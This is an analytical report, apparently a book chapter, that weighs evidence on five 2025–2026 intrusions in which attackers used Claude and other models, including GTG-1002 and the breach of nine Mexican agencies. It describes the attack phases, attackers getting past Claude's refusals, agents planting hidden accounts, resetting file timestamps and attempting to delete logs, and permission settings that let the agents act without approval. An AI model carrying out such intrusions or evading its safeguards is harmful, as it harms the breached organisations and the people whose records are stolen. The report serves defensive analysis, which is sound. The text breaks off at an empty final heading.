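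According to Klein, Anthropic's usage logs showed the group working mostly from nine to six and taking weekends off. If those logs include what Claude did as well as what people typed, the agents mostly stopped when the staff went home, which suggests that they needed someone's approval every few hours and were not left running overnight. By contrast, Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, told Congress that AI agents would free attackers from the need for food or sleep.

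### The campaign phase by phase

People built software, which Anthropic calls a framework, to direct Claude. It gave jobs to several copies of Claude Code, tracked their progress and connected them to security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of the tools were free and widely available. Anthropic divides what followed into six phases.

In the first phase, a person entered a target and Claude had almost no role. The framework could then set Claude to work on several targets at once.

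In the second phase, Claude listed the targets' systems, studied how users logged in and looked for weaknesses. It worked with very little guidance and kept separate records for each target. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's whole network and identified the databases. According to Klein, a person then reviewed the list of systems before Claude could start testing them.

Testing was the third phase. In Anthropic's example, Claude finds a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf. It writes an exploit, confirms that it would work and reports back. A person reads the report and approves the attack before Claude uses the exploit to break in and look around. Claude's part takes one to four hours, and the person's takes two to ten minutes.

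The fourth phase was lateral movement. A person had to authorise the use of stolen passwords and approve access to particularly sensitive systems. Claude tried the passwords on databases and other internal systems, and worked out which systems each one opened and what privileges it gave.

Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, when it collected data. In Anthropic's example, it logs in to a database, identifies the most powerful accounts, downloads the results and sorts them by their value to a spy. This takes two to six hours. The person then spends five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. Before that review, Claude creates a hidden account for getting back in later, which is risky because defenders could notice it. The example doesn't show whether the person ordered this in advance or left it to Claude.

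The sixth phase, documentation, ran throughout the campaign and required no approval. Claude kept files on the passwords, systems and data it found, so one operator could take over from another. Anthropic saw signs that the attackers later passed their access to other teams.

In its online summary, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6" important human decisions per "hacking campaign". The company uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the attack on a single target. If it meant a single target, 30 targets would have required 120 to 180 decisions. The real total would be lower, because most of the attacks failed and many probably never reached the later approvals. If it meant the whole operation, people made about five important decisions in all, which is hard to reconcile with Klein's account of a review after every scan.

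### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

The figure is AI's share of the campaign's "tactical work", but Anthropic never defined a unit for measuring that work. The company put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Graham called the figure a share of "tasks" in his written statement to Congress and a share of the work "that previously required humans to do" in his spoken remarks.

These measures can produce different results. In Anthropic's two timed examples, people account for about 3 to 5 percent of the working time if the short reviews are matched with the short jobs and the long reviews with the long ones. The human share would be smaller if each scan and login counted as a task, and larger if the work of building the framework were included.

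Anthropic based its estimate on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", and could see only how the attackers used Claude. Its logs would not include the hours people spent choosing targets, working with other tools or reading stolen documents. The figure therefore describes AI's share of only the work done through Claude. People probably did much of the work outside Claude, so AI's share of the whole operation was probably lower.

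The speed of the requests shows that nobody typed each command. Anthropic first wrote that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at its peak, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Mike Bell's commentary for SC Media, written within a day of the disclosure, gives the original figure. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person, but it isn't unusual for software. Ten copies of Claude, each making one request every five seconds, would make two requests a second in total.

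None of this shows who made the important choices. Suppose a spy uses an AI agent to steal an engineering firm's secret bid for a bridge contract. The agent does 90 of the 100 steps. The spy does the other ten, which include choosing the firm, telling the agent to avoid the email server because the firm's security staff watch it closely, and picking the right folder from the eleven the agent found.

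Suppose that in a second operation the agent makes all those choices itself, and the spy's ten steps are chores such as renting a server, paying the bill and typing "continue". The agent's share is still 90 percent. But a short script could have replaced the spy in this operation, while the first might have set off an alarm or ended with the wrong folder without the spy.

GTG-1002 falls between these two. People picked the targets and could stop the attack at several points, but Claude decided which passwords to try where and which stolen data looked valuable. A person who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of work has to rely heavily on the agent's summary. Anthropic hasn't published how often the operators refused a request or sent Claude back to try something else, so the approvals may have been careful decisions or little more than a formality. Jen Easterly, a former director of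 the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure at the time but wrote that "how often humans had to intervene" was still unknown.

### The limits that Anthropic reported

Claude's false reports of success included passwords that didn't work and supposedly important discoveries that turned out to be publicly available information. The attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found, which slowed them down. Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

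The agent can discover some of these mistakes without human help. A made-up password fails at the first login, and the agent can try the next one. But someone who knows what is valuable has to notice that a supposedly secret document is also on the company's public website, because nothing inside the victim's network shows this. In November 2025, an attacker who left Claude to run a whole campaign unattended might still have broken into some organisations, but would have risked wasting hours on false leads and stealing worthless files.

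Graham agreed with the critics that the techniques weren't fundamentally new. He also told Congress that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points, which goes further than the evidence. The framework made Claude wait for approval at some points, but the attackers may have wanted this even if Claude had been perfectly reliable. A spy agency has good reason to decide for itself which foreign governments to break into, because getting caught can cause a diplomatic crisis. The approvals show how much freedom the attackers gave Claude, which may have been less than it could have handled.

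These limits applied to the models available in 2025. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its September misuse report that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations in the report.

### What others have confirmed

Within two weeks of the disclosure, the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about GTG-1002. In its letter, the committee attributed its description of the campaign to Anthropic's report. It used more cautious words than Anthropic had, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of its announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

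Graham testified under oath, which gives his account more weight than a press release, but he was an Anthropic employee describing Anthropic's evidence. Other speakers at the hearing added details that he hadn't supplied. Representative Seth Magaziner described an attack "against our country", and Coates wrote of targets "across the United States". In his statement, Graham mentioned only "foreign governments and global companies".

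The extortion case has received something closer to official confirmation. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026, she said that attackers had used "an AI tool" to extort government, healthcare and emergency services as well as religious institutions (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). She didn't name Claude, but the kinds of victim match those in Anthropic's report. She dated the operation to August 2025, when Anthropic published its account, although the company later wrote that it had identified the case in June. This suggests she may have relied on Anthropic's report rather than on separate intelligence.

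Gabbard did not mention GTG-1002. The cyber section of the written assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) does not mention it either, even though that section calls China the "most active and persistent" cyber threat to American networks. Intelligence agencies often have reasons not to discuss a case, so the omission is weak evidence against Anthropic's account. But the assessment offers no support for the attribution to China.

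MITRE added the campaign to its widely used ATT&CK catalogue as entry C0062, in the version released on 28 April 2026. The entry, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, cites the same source for all of the roughly two dozen techniques it lists, and its data file, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, identifies that source as Anthropic's November report. The entry therefore does not independently confirm Anthropic's account, and it contains no victims' names, indicators of compromise or new evidence. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, and refers to a "likely China nexus" group.

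C0062 puts Anthropic's account into a standard vocabulary. A bank's security team can use the list to check whether it would notice each technique on its own network. It can't learn much about how independently the AI worked, because a person could have used nearly all the same techniques. Anthropic staff ran into this problem when they sorted a year of AI-enabled attacks using the previous version of ATT&CK. They concluded that the catalogue didn't fully capture what made these attackers dangerous, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks*. They gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100 because an agent had linked ordinary techniques together by itself, which the catalogue had no category for (AESOP Academy, 2026). In October 2026, MITRE added techniques that focus on AI.

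## The breach of nine Mexican government agencies

The Mexican breach left far more evidence than GTG-1002, because the attacker's rented servers held scripts, stolen data and the attacker's conversations with Claude. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up founded in 2024, recovered these files in February 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1430* (2026) lists Gambit's first post on the case, titled "Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play." The title reads like a sales pitch, and Gambit had announced $61 million in funding the week before, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Gambit published its full technical report in April.

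Two other security companies obtained files from the attacker's servers. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes a campaign the company was already tracking, which it matched to the one Gambit reported using Gambit's published indicators of compromise. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) uses logs from one server to date the first intrusion to 27 December 2025. Evidence from other companies therefore supports the outline of the attack, but the well-known counts of commands and sessions come only from Gambit.

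### From the first break-in to forged tax certificates

The attacker began preparing in November 2025, according to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a summary of Gambit's technical report. Before touching a live system, the attacker organised a project, wrote prompts and drew up a list of approved commands, presumably so that the agent wouldn't have to ask before running each one.

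An early target was the federal tax authority (SAT). Claude refused to help at first, but about 40 minutes later the attacker was running commands on one of the authority's public-facing servers. Claude once revised an attack script eight times in seven minutes. Trend Micro learned from the conversations that the attacker had broken into six government bodies by 4 January, eight days after the first intrusion.

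The attacker collected information from 305 internal servers at the tax authority. The attacker also built a service that pulled taxpayers' details live from several government databases, and used those details to forge official tax certificates. The forgeries looked authentic because the data in them was real and current. Check Point Research calls the attack financially motivated, and a forgery service fits that description better than it fits espionage. The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility began in January, and the campaign ended in mid-February.

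The nine intrusions differed greatly in scale, as SOCRadar's list of the losses shows.

| Organisation | What the attacker took or reached |
|---|---|
| Federal tax authority (SAT) | 195 million taxpayer records, 52 million directory records |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records, 3.6 million property-owner records |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records, 17,000 records of domestic violence victims, 37 database servers |
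| National Electoral Institute | 13,800 voter-card records |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records, 2,000 accounts with readable passwords |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records, 5,000 bid records |
| Tamaulipas state | The system that manages staff logins |
| Mexico City health department | An email server |

### Claude Code for intrusion, GPT-4.1 for analysis

The attacker used the two models for different tasks. Claude Code worked inside the victims' networks, where it wrote and corrected exploits, gained administrator privileges and set up hidden connections that let the attacker reach more machines. A custom program collected each server's settings, running software and stored passwords and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which analysed them and produced 2,597 reports on the tax authority's 305 servers.

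Portnox, a company that sells network access controls, says these reports scored each server by how useful it was for reaching others and set out attacks that were ready to run. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said the attacker learned from the reports "exactly which internal targets to attack next and what credentials to use", according to Security Boulevard. The attacker then used them to set tasks for new Claude sessions. For example, a report might show that a password stored on a payroll server also opens a database. The attacker could start a session, give Claude the password and the database's address, and ask it to copy the contents. The output of that session would then be used in more reports.

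This loop makes it harder to say who chose the targets. The attacker decided to go after the tax authority, but GPT-4.1 recommended which of its 305 servers to attack next. If the attacker mostly passed those recommendations on to Claude, AI made many of the choices inside the network. If the attacker used only a few of the reports, GPT-4.1 supplied analysis to a person who was still making the choices.

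Check Point's July press release confuses the roles of Claude Code and GPT-4.1 in the breach. It puts the phrase "generating 5,317 AI-executed commands across 34 attack sessions" directly after GPT-4.1 and before the analysis of stolen data, as if the analysis had produced the commands. Neither the report nor Check Point Research's earlier digest makes that connection, and the digest links the commands to the attacker's typed instructions. The attacker used GPT-4.1 to write reports. The commands make sense only as the work of an agent inside the victims' networks, which was Claude Code's role.

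### About five commands per instruction

Gambit counted 1,088 instructions, 5,317 commands and 34 sessions, an average of 4.9 commands per instruction and 32 instructions per session. The attacker typed an average of about 22 instructions a day over the roughly 50 days from 27 December to mid-February.

These figures support the claim that AI did most of the hands-on work, just as a colleague who takes several actions on one instruction has done the work, not the person who gave it. The average may understate how much the agent did in response to a single instruction. If 1,000 of the instructions were questions and corrections that led to no command, the other 88 would have produced about 60 commands each. Check Point Research gives one example of the agent going beyond its latest instruction. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, the agent copied the file of encrypted passwords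 and reset the dates on files to hide its changes. Both steps were consistent with material the attacker had supplied earlier, so "unprompted" here means without a new instruction.

The same figures show that a person was involved throughout. The attacker in Mexico typed an average of 32 instructions per session, while Anthropic estimated four to six important human decisions per campaign in GTG-1002. Most of the instructions were surely less important than Anthropic's "decisions", but their number shows that the attacker didn't leave the agent to work alone. The attacker also asked the models to explain unfamiliar systems, so some of the 1,088 instructions were attempts to understand the network rather than simply prompts for the agent to continue.

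Trend Micro provides the best evidence on this point because its researchers read the conversations. They found that the attacker "didn't fully delegate operations to the AI agent", but supervised it and interrupted to correct it whenever it went off course. Trend Micro concludes that the attacker used the agent "primarily as an assistant", although in the same article it counts the campaign among the first it has seen in which AI agents carried out attacks from entry to theft. It lists testing stolen passwords, searching databases and downloading copies of them among the agent's tasks, which is an operator's work by Check Point's definition. However, the dates Trend Micro gives for the six intrusions cover only the first nine days. The attacker may have trusted the agent more by February, or may have needed to step in more often on harder networks.

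AI did the vast majority of the technical work, but Gambit found that the attacker hacked into several of the victims manually, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Claude Code generated about 75 percent of the commands run remotely on victims' machines. If the 5,317 commands make up that 75 percent, about 1,770 more came from another source, such as the attacker's own typing or ordinary scripts, but SOCRadar doesn't say in its summary whether both figures come from the same count.

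Claude Code was therefore an operator in Check Point's sense. But the attacker typed 22 instructions a day and interrupted the agent when it strayed, which doesn't fit the "minimal human direction" Lotem Finkelstein describes in the introduction to Check Point Research's report.

### Claude's refusals

Claude recognised the first requests as attacks and refused them. According to Trend Micro, it also often refused requests that named a government body as the target. Portnox says the models asked for proof that the attacker had permission, objected to techniques for avoiding detection and refused some tasks outright. SC Media reports that Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command histories. The attacker eventually got past these safeguards.

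The attacker still spent considerable effort dealing with the refusals and abandoned some approaches because of them. The refusals also help to explain why so many instructions were necessary, since a person had to respond each time the model refused. If the attacker had given the model a single goal and left it to run, a refusal would probably have stopped the work. Some of the human involvement may therefore reflect the model's safeguards rather than an inability to continue alone. A model without safeguards might have needed fewer than 1,088 instructions to do the same work.

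### The water utility

The company that runs Monterrey's water and drainage had the most dangerous systems of the nine victims. Gambit asked Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial equipment, to examine the intrusion there. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI wrote.

The attacker told Claude to explore the utility's office network. Claude found a server running software that connects office computers with the machinery's control systems, and identified it as an important target because it might lead to those systems. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker knew much about them. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, found that a single password protected the login page, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked,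 and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the control systems.

This episode is the agent's clearest show of initiative in the case. The attacker supplied a broad goal, and Claude picked out a target that the attacker might have overlooked. But it then tried to guess passwords, one of the oldest attack techniques, and failed. OODA Loop's *AI-Driven Cyberattack on Mexico Couldn’t Breach OT Systems* calls the breach the first "truly artificial intelligence-directed cyberattack". Dragos is more restrained, calling Claude the "primary technical executor". It says that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial systems, though they make such systems easier for an intruder to notice.

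Dragos also reports that Claude built tools quickly. It wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for use inside compromised networks and named it "BACKUPOSINT v9.0 APEX PREDATOR". The modules rely on publicly known methods. A separate command-and-control framework went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Writing that much code by hand would have taken days or weeks, so AI saved the attacker a great deal of labour, whether or not it was making the decisions.

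### Outdated defences

The attacker had 20 exploits tailored to 20 flaws that were already listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Some of the systems were so old that their makers no longer supported them. Oasis Security found that the attacker had looked for outdated web applications and for login pages that allowed unlimited guesses.

Once inside a network, the attacker often found few internal barriers. Portnox describes movement across the tax authority's 305 servers as "largely unimpeded". Passwords stored in settings files opened databases elsewhere, and passwords cracked on one server also worked on neighbouring ones. In Jalisco, the attacker took over the system that ran the state's virtual machines and reached 37 of its 38 database servers. Portnox sells products that address these weaknesses, but SOCRadar and Dragos give similar explanations.

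The water utility was better defended. The attacker did what Dragos called significant damage to its office network, but tried several ways of going further and failed. SOCRadar attributes this to more careful updating, better handling of passwords and a setting that stops intruders from reusing intercepted logins. Trend Micro also saw attempts fail because the agent could find no route to other machines. Since ordinary precautions stopped the agent in some places, its success elsewhere is as much evidence of weaknesses in the victims' networks as of the model's ability.

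### Attackers, agencies and records

Most accounts, including those from Check Point Research, SOCRadar, Oasis Security and Portnox, describe one attacker. Much of the alarm about the case depends on this, because it would mean that one person did a team's work. But Live Science, citing Gambit's researchers, refers to "a small group of individuals", and OODA Loop calls the attackers a small band. The files show what was typed and when, but several people could have shared a keyboard or an account. Even a group of three would have needed help to work through 305 servers and nine organisations in seven weeks, so the case that AI contributed holds either way, though the claim that it replaced a whole team is less certain.

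Accounts also differ on the number of victims. On 4 March, *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reported at least ten victim agencies, including one financial institution. Gambit's later, fuller report is the better source and lists nine organisations, none of them a bank. "Agencies" is a loose term for these nine, because four are entire state governments. In Jalisco alone, the attacker planted hidden software in 20 state agencies.

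Early coverage reported 195 million stolen records, while Hiru News, reporting on Check Point's July report, gave 400 million. The lower figure covers only the tax authority's taxpayer records. The higher one probably adds the civil registry's 220 million, for a total of 415 million. All the records listed in the table would total nearly 490 million.

These figures count records, not people. Mexico has about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million taxpayer records must include companies, people who have died or duplicates. The civil registry keeps separate records of births, marriages and deaths, and one person can appear in all three. Portnox's phrase "hundreds of millions of citizens" therefore cannot be right. The number of records is compatible with the early estimate that the attacker copied 150 gigabytes. That would be about 360 characters for each of the 415 million records, enough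 for a name, an address and a few numbers.

Sources also differ on how long the breach lasted. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), which reflects Gambit's first findings, gives roughly a month. The technical report extends the period to mid-February, for a total of about seven weeks.

### What the authorities and the AI companies said

Several Mexican authorities denied that anyone had breached their systems. A blog post, gu-log's *A Hacker Used Claude to Steal 195 Million Mexican Tax Records* (2026), reports that the tax authority reviewed its logs and found no evidence of a breach, and that the electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months. Jalisco's government said that only federal systems were affected.

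The tax authority's denial is the least convincing. Oasis Security found files on the attacker's server that appeared to come from a tax administration, and clean logs are weak evidence because the attacker had been trying to delete log entries. The public evidence is thinner for Jalisco and the electoral institute. Oasis Security's list of targets includes neither, so the evidence that the attacker breached them comes mainly from Gambit. Mexican authorities have wrongly denied breaches before. In 2024, after Oaxaca's state government denied a theft of police data, the hacker defaced the government's website to prove the theft, according to CloudSEK, a security company.

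Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts, according to a Bloomberg report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. The company also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, included probes that could disrupt such misuse. This order of events suggests that Anthropic acted only after hearing from Gambit. If so, its own monitoring had missed or failed to stop an attacker who used Claude for about seven weeks. In GTG-1002, by contrast, Anthropic noticed the attackers itself.

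OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its tools had refused to comply. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports from GPT-4.1, unless OpenAI was describing other requests. A request to summarise a server's settings looks much like routine IT work, so it may not have triggered a refusal.

### Whether the attacker returned

Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, later described an intrusion in April 2026 at a Mexican transport organisation. It attributed the activity to a cluster called CL-CRI-1131, which also targeted federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 cites Gambit's report and discusses the earlier breach alongside its own case, but does not explicitly say that the same attacker was responsible for both.

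The one strong link between the cluster and the Mexican breach is a shared internet address. Unit 42 lists the address as one the cluster was using on 27 February, three days after Gambit's first post, and it belongs to the server that Oasis Security examined for its account of the breach. The server could have passed to a new customer by then, as rented servers do, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that customer had also been attacking Mexico's federal government.

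However, the use of the same server doesn't prove that one attacker was behind both operations. Unit 42 found that CL-CRI-1131 and a separate group attacking Brazilian banks had used overlapping relay servers, but still treats them as two clusters. CloudSEK studied CL-CRI-1131 under the name Operation Escaneo and attributed it, with medium confidence, to a group called MexicanMafia. It noted that nobody had attributed Gambit's case to that group, but saw enough overlap to write that the newer attacker was "following the same footsteps", which could describe the same people or an imitator.

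The companies also disagree about the newer attacker's ability. CloudSEK describes a disciplined, well-resourced group with its own scanning software. Unit 42 watched someone fail repeatedly to copy a password database, work through a series of numbered scripts and leave an AI chat interface exposed to the internet. Unit 42's description is closer to the person in Gambit's files, who also needed many attempts and left the evidence on an unprotected server. The two cases are probably connected, though the evidence doesn't establish that one person was behind both. If it was the same attacker, Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans interrupted the work for two months at most. By April, the cluster was running its own interface that could switch between different companies' models.

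## Three other intrusions, and the cases side by side

Check Point Research gives the remaining three cases one sentence each in its passage on AI as a live attack operator. The investigators' own reports show AI in very different roles. One attacker, who stole website passwords, used it to repair software. Another, who copied an internal database in May 2026, seems to have let an agent choose its own commands. The third asked two models for plans and often failed to carry them out.

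### Bissa Scanner

One criminal used a program called Bissa Scanner to break into websites in bulk. It exploited React2Shell, a flaw in the popular website-building toolkit React that lets outsiders run their own code on a site's server. The program took addresses from long lists, tried the exploit on each, and searched every server it entered for passwords and access keys. According to The DFIR Report, it scanned millions of sites and broke into more than 900.

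The scanner mainly stole .env files, where developers store the passwords and keys that a program needs to reach other services. It took them from servers it had broken into, although Check Point Research writes that such files were "accidentally left exposed online". The attacker's online archive held more than 30,000 files with different names from 12 days in April 2026. Keys to AI services, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, were the largest category. Thieves sell stolen AI accounts to people who want to use a model in someone else's name and at that person's expense.

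Saved conversations on the attacker's server show that Claude Code read the scanner's code, worked out why it missed some targets, reviewed test results and wrote documentation detailed enough to rebuild parts of the system. The attacker also ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, on one of Anthropic's models. The scanner carried out the break-ins, using the same prepared exploit each time, and The DFIR Report describes no break-in that Claude itself carried out. If Anthropic had banned the attacker, the scanner would have kept breaking into websites, but the attacker would have had to fix the scanner's next fault without Claude's help.

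After each successful break-in, the scanner sent the attacker a one-line Telegram message listing the victim, the privileges gained and the kinds of secrets within reach. The attacker could sort through hundreds of victims this way, and concentrated on financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies. Check Point Research lists this prioritising among the AI's tasks. The DFIR Report mentions AI-assisted sorting only in general terms, and its specific findings about the choice of victims concern the attacker and the Telegram messages. It describes three organisations whose payroll, banking or tax records were on the server, but found direct evidence of the scanner's exploit at only one of them.

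The investigators were Zach Stanford of Microsoft and Renzon Cruz of Unit 42, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026). They published the attacker's Telegram names, web domains and storage locations, but withheld the exposed server's address because the stolen data was so sensitive.

Check Point Research notes in its March-April digest that nobody documented any attempt to get round Claude's safeguards in this case. That fits the work involved, since a request to find out why a program skips some addresses looks like ordinary programming and is hard for an AI company to recognise as part of a crime.

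### The database theft of 10 May 2026

The best evidence of an agent making its own choices comes from Sysdig, which sells security monitoring for cloud systems. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack that began on a marimo notebook, a web-based tool for writing and running data analysis code. A known flaw let the attacker run commands on the machine without a password.

Thirty seconds later, the attacker was searching the machine for passwords and keys, and found two that opened an Amazon cloud account. That account contained a store of secrets, including the login key for a gateway server through which staff reach internal machines. The attacker used the key to open eight sessions on the gateway, found the password for an internal database, and copied data from it. The work on the gateway took 113 seconds.

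Clark writes that the whole attack took less than an hour, and Check Point Research repeats this. But his own timeline runs from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23, almost 69 minutes. Nothing happened for 48 of those minutes, between the end of the notebook session and the first use of a stolen cloud key, so the active work took about 21 minutes. Clark thinks the attacker was moving the keys from one set of tools to another during the pause, though in that passage he says it lasted four minutes. A person may well have moved the keys by hand.

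### Script, person or agent

Speed alone doesn't show that an agent was at work, because an ordinary script is fast too. Clark asks whether someone had written the commands beforehand or a language model composed them during the attack. He gives four reasons for thinking it was a model.

Later commands used information that earlier ones had returned. The attacker listed the secrets in the cloud account and about 20 seconds later requested the one that held the login key. On the gateway, one command printed a file containing the database password, and the three database commands that followed used it. Clark concedes that a script could do this if it had enough code for extracting values from text, but its programmer would have had to foresee where each value would appear.

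The choice of data also looks improvised. Nothing on the gateway showed what the database was for. The attacker asked for a list of its tables, copied one called "credential" eight seconds later, and then copied six tables with a single command. Clark thinks a model guessed the table names, because they resemble those in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, except that Langflow has no "credential" table. A guess is weak evidence of an agent, since a script can also contain a list of promising names. The attacker may instead have seen "credential" in the list that had just come back, which would be better evidence because something would have had to read the list before choosing.

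The format of the commands suited a language model. They printed dividing lines between results, cut some results off after 30 or 40 lines, and switched off the feature that pauses long output so a person can read it. Someone typing at a keyboard doesn't need the dividing lines, and a thief's script would normally save everything to a file. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so short, clearly divided results help it. Clark acknowledges that a careful programmer might do any one of these things, but he thinks the combination points to an agent.

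One group of commands began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". It reads like a note made halfway through a task, although programmers put comments in scripts too. Clark argues that nobody could have typed it while sending commands at "sub-second" intervals from six internet addresses. This is his least careful argument, because the commands he reproduces are 8 to 22 seconds apart and a relay service can change the sender's address automatically. A person could have pasted in prepared commands at that rate. It would be much harder to read each result and write several new commands in the same time, so even the slower rate is evidence for an agent.

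Together, these signs make an agent the most likely explanation for the final two minutes. The evidence for the earlier stages is weaker, and Clark says the agent's role becomes "unmistakable" on the gateway. Sysdig's evidence can't establish Alger's (2026) claim in Security Magazine that AI drove the entire attack. It includes the commands that reached the machines, but not the model's name or the instructions someone gave the agent. The attacker is also unknown (The Hacker News, 2026).

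Clark is more restrained about what the case means, saying, "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI." He sees the change as one of cost. An attacker who relies on scripts has to spend time programming for each new kind of target, while an attacker with an agent pays to run the model and lets it work out the steps as it goes.

The case is also an exception to Check Point Research's statement that attackers' mistakes exposed the AI in every case in the chapter. Sysdig recognised the agent from commands recorded during the attack, so it is possible for defenders to detect one. But Clark doesn't identify the owner of the machines. If they were decoys, which security companies often set up to study attackers, the case is weak evidence about whether an ordinary company would have noticed the agent.

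### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate devices are Fortinet firewalls that also let employees connect to an office network from outside. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (AWS, 2026), from Amazon's threat-intelligence team. The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check on who was logging in, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw.

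Each device stored more passwords and a description of the network behind it. The attacker used these to enter the networks and, in several organisations, copied the complete database of staff passwords. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which suggests preparation for ransomware, because victims who can restore their data have less reason to pay.

Amazon found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write most of the tools and attack plans and the other for help moving through a particular network. In one case, the attacker gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to get into machines the attacker had not yet been able to reach.

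Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) covered Amazon's findings on 20 February. The next day, the blog Cyber and Ramen published an independent researcher's investigation, based on an exposed server with more than 1,400 files. According to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*, the server held a custom program called ARXON, which sent information from victims' networks to Claude and to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and received attack plans and rankings of targets. It also held a second program that connected to many networks at once, and a settings file that allowed Claude to run several hacking tools without asking for permission each time.

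CyberInsider concludes that the two investigations appear to describe the same campaign, and the details support this. Both involve stolen FortiGate settings, two AI services, the same free scanning tools, attacks on the same brand of backup server, and files the attacker left publicly accessible. But Amazon didn't name the AI services, as The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* points out. The claim that they were DeepSeek and Claude comes only from Cyber and Ramen.

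The figures don't match either. Files on the exposed server show one of the attacker's programs working through 2,516 targets in 106 countries, while Amazon counted over 600 devices in 55 countries. Amazon counted devices the attacker had got into, whereas the longer list may include targets the attacker only tried to get into. However, CyberInsider also says the attacker had thousands of stolen device settings. If so, either Amazon's count is much too low or the attacker got many of the settings elsewhere.

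Amazon rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but couldn't fix a failed exploit or find another way in when a plan didn't work. Nearly everything beyond the simplest automated attacks failed, and the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim. The attacker's notes on one network described the main targets as "well-protected".

These failures give reason to doubt that an agent did most of the hands-on work. An agent with as much freedom as Claude had in Mexico should have kept revising its faulty scripts, but Amazon describes a person who received good plans and got stuck when the network didn't match them. However, Cyber Security News reports that the attacker's system used Claude to run hacking tools autonomously inside networks. The settings file shows that the attacker had allowed this, but not how often Claude did it.

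Amazon discusses all this under the heading "AI as a force multiplier". Check Point now considers that phrase outdated, yet one of the five cases it cites is a campaign whose main investigators still thought the phrase was right.

### The five cases in one table

| | GTG-1002 | Mexican breach | Bissa Scanner | Database theft | FortiGate campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of attack** | Detected September 2025 | December 2025 to February 2026 | From September 2025 until at least April 2026 | 10 May 2026 | January to February 2026 |
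| **Reporter** | Anthropic, November 2025 | Gambit Security, February and April 2026 | The DFIR Report, April 2026 | Clark, for Sysdig, May 2026 | AWS and Cyber and Ramen, February 2026 |
| **Type of attacker** | Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Criminal, probably one person | Criminal, one person | Unknown | Criminal, one person or a small group |
| **Work done by AI** | Most of the work inside networks, from scanning to sorting data | Most of the commands, and analysis of servers | Repair and improvement of the scanner | At least the search of the gateway and the copying of data | Plans and tools, and perhaps some commands |
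| **Decisions left to people** | Targets, and approval of exploits, password use and data to take | Targets, frequent instructions and corrections | When to run the scanner, and probably which victims to pursue | Unknown | Targets, which plans to try, when to give up |
| **How it came to light** | Anthropic's monitoring | Attacker's unprotected server | Attacker's exposed server | Commands that Sysdig recorded | Attacker's exposed server |
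| **Evidence published** | Description of each phase, no indicators of compromise | Counts of instructions and commands, indicators of compromise | Telegram names, domains and storage locations, but no server address | Timeline, many of the commands, internet addresses | Two internet addresses, details from the attacker's files |

Check Point Research says the attacker in the Mexican case "ran the same architecture" as the Chinese group in GTG-1002. That is too strong, because the Chinese group directed Claude through software it had built, while the other attacker typed instructions to Claude. Check Point Research's digest two months earlier called the architecture "similar", which is more accurate.

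### What the July report adds to those of 2025

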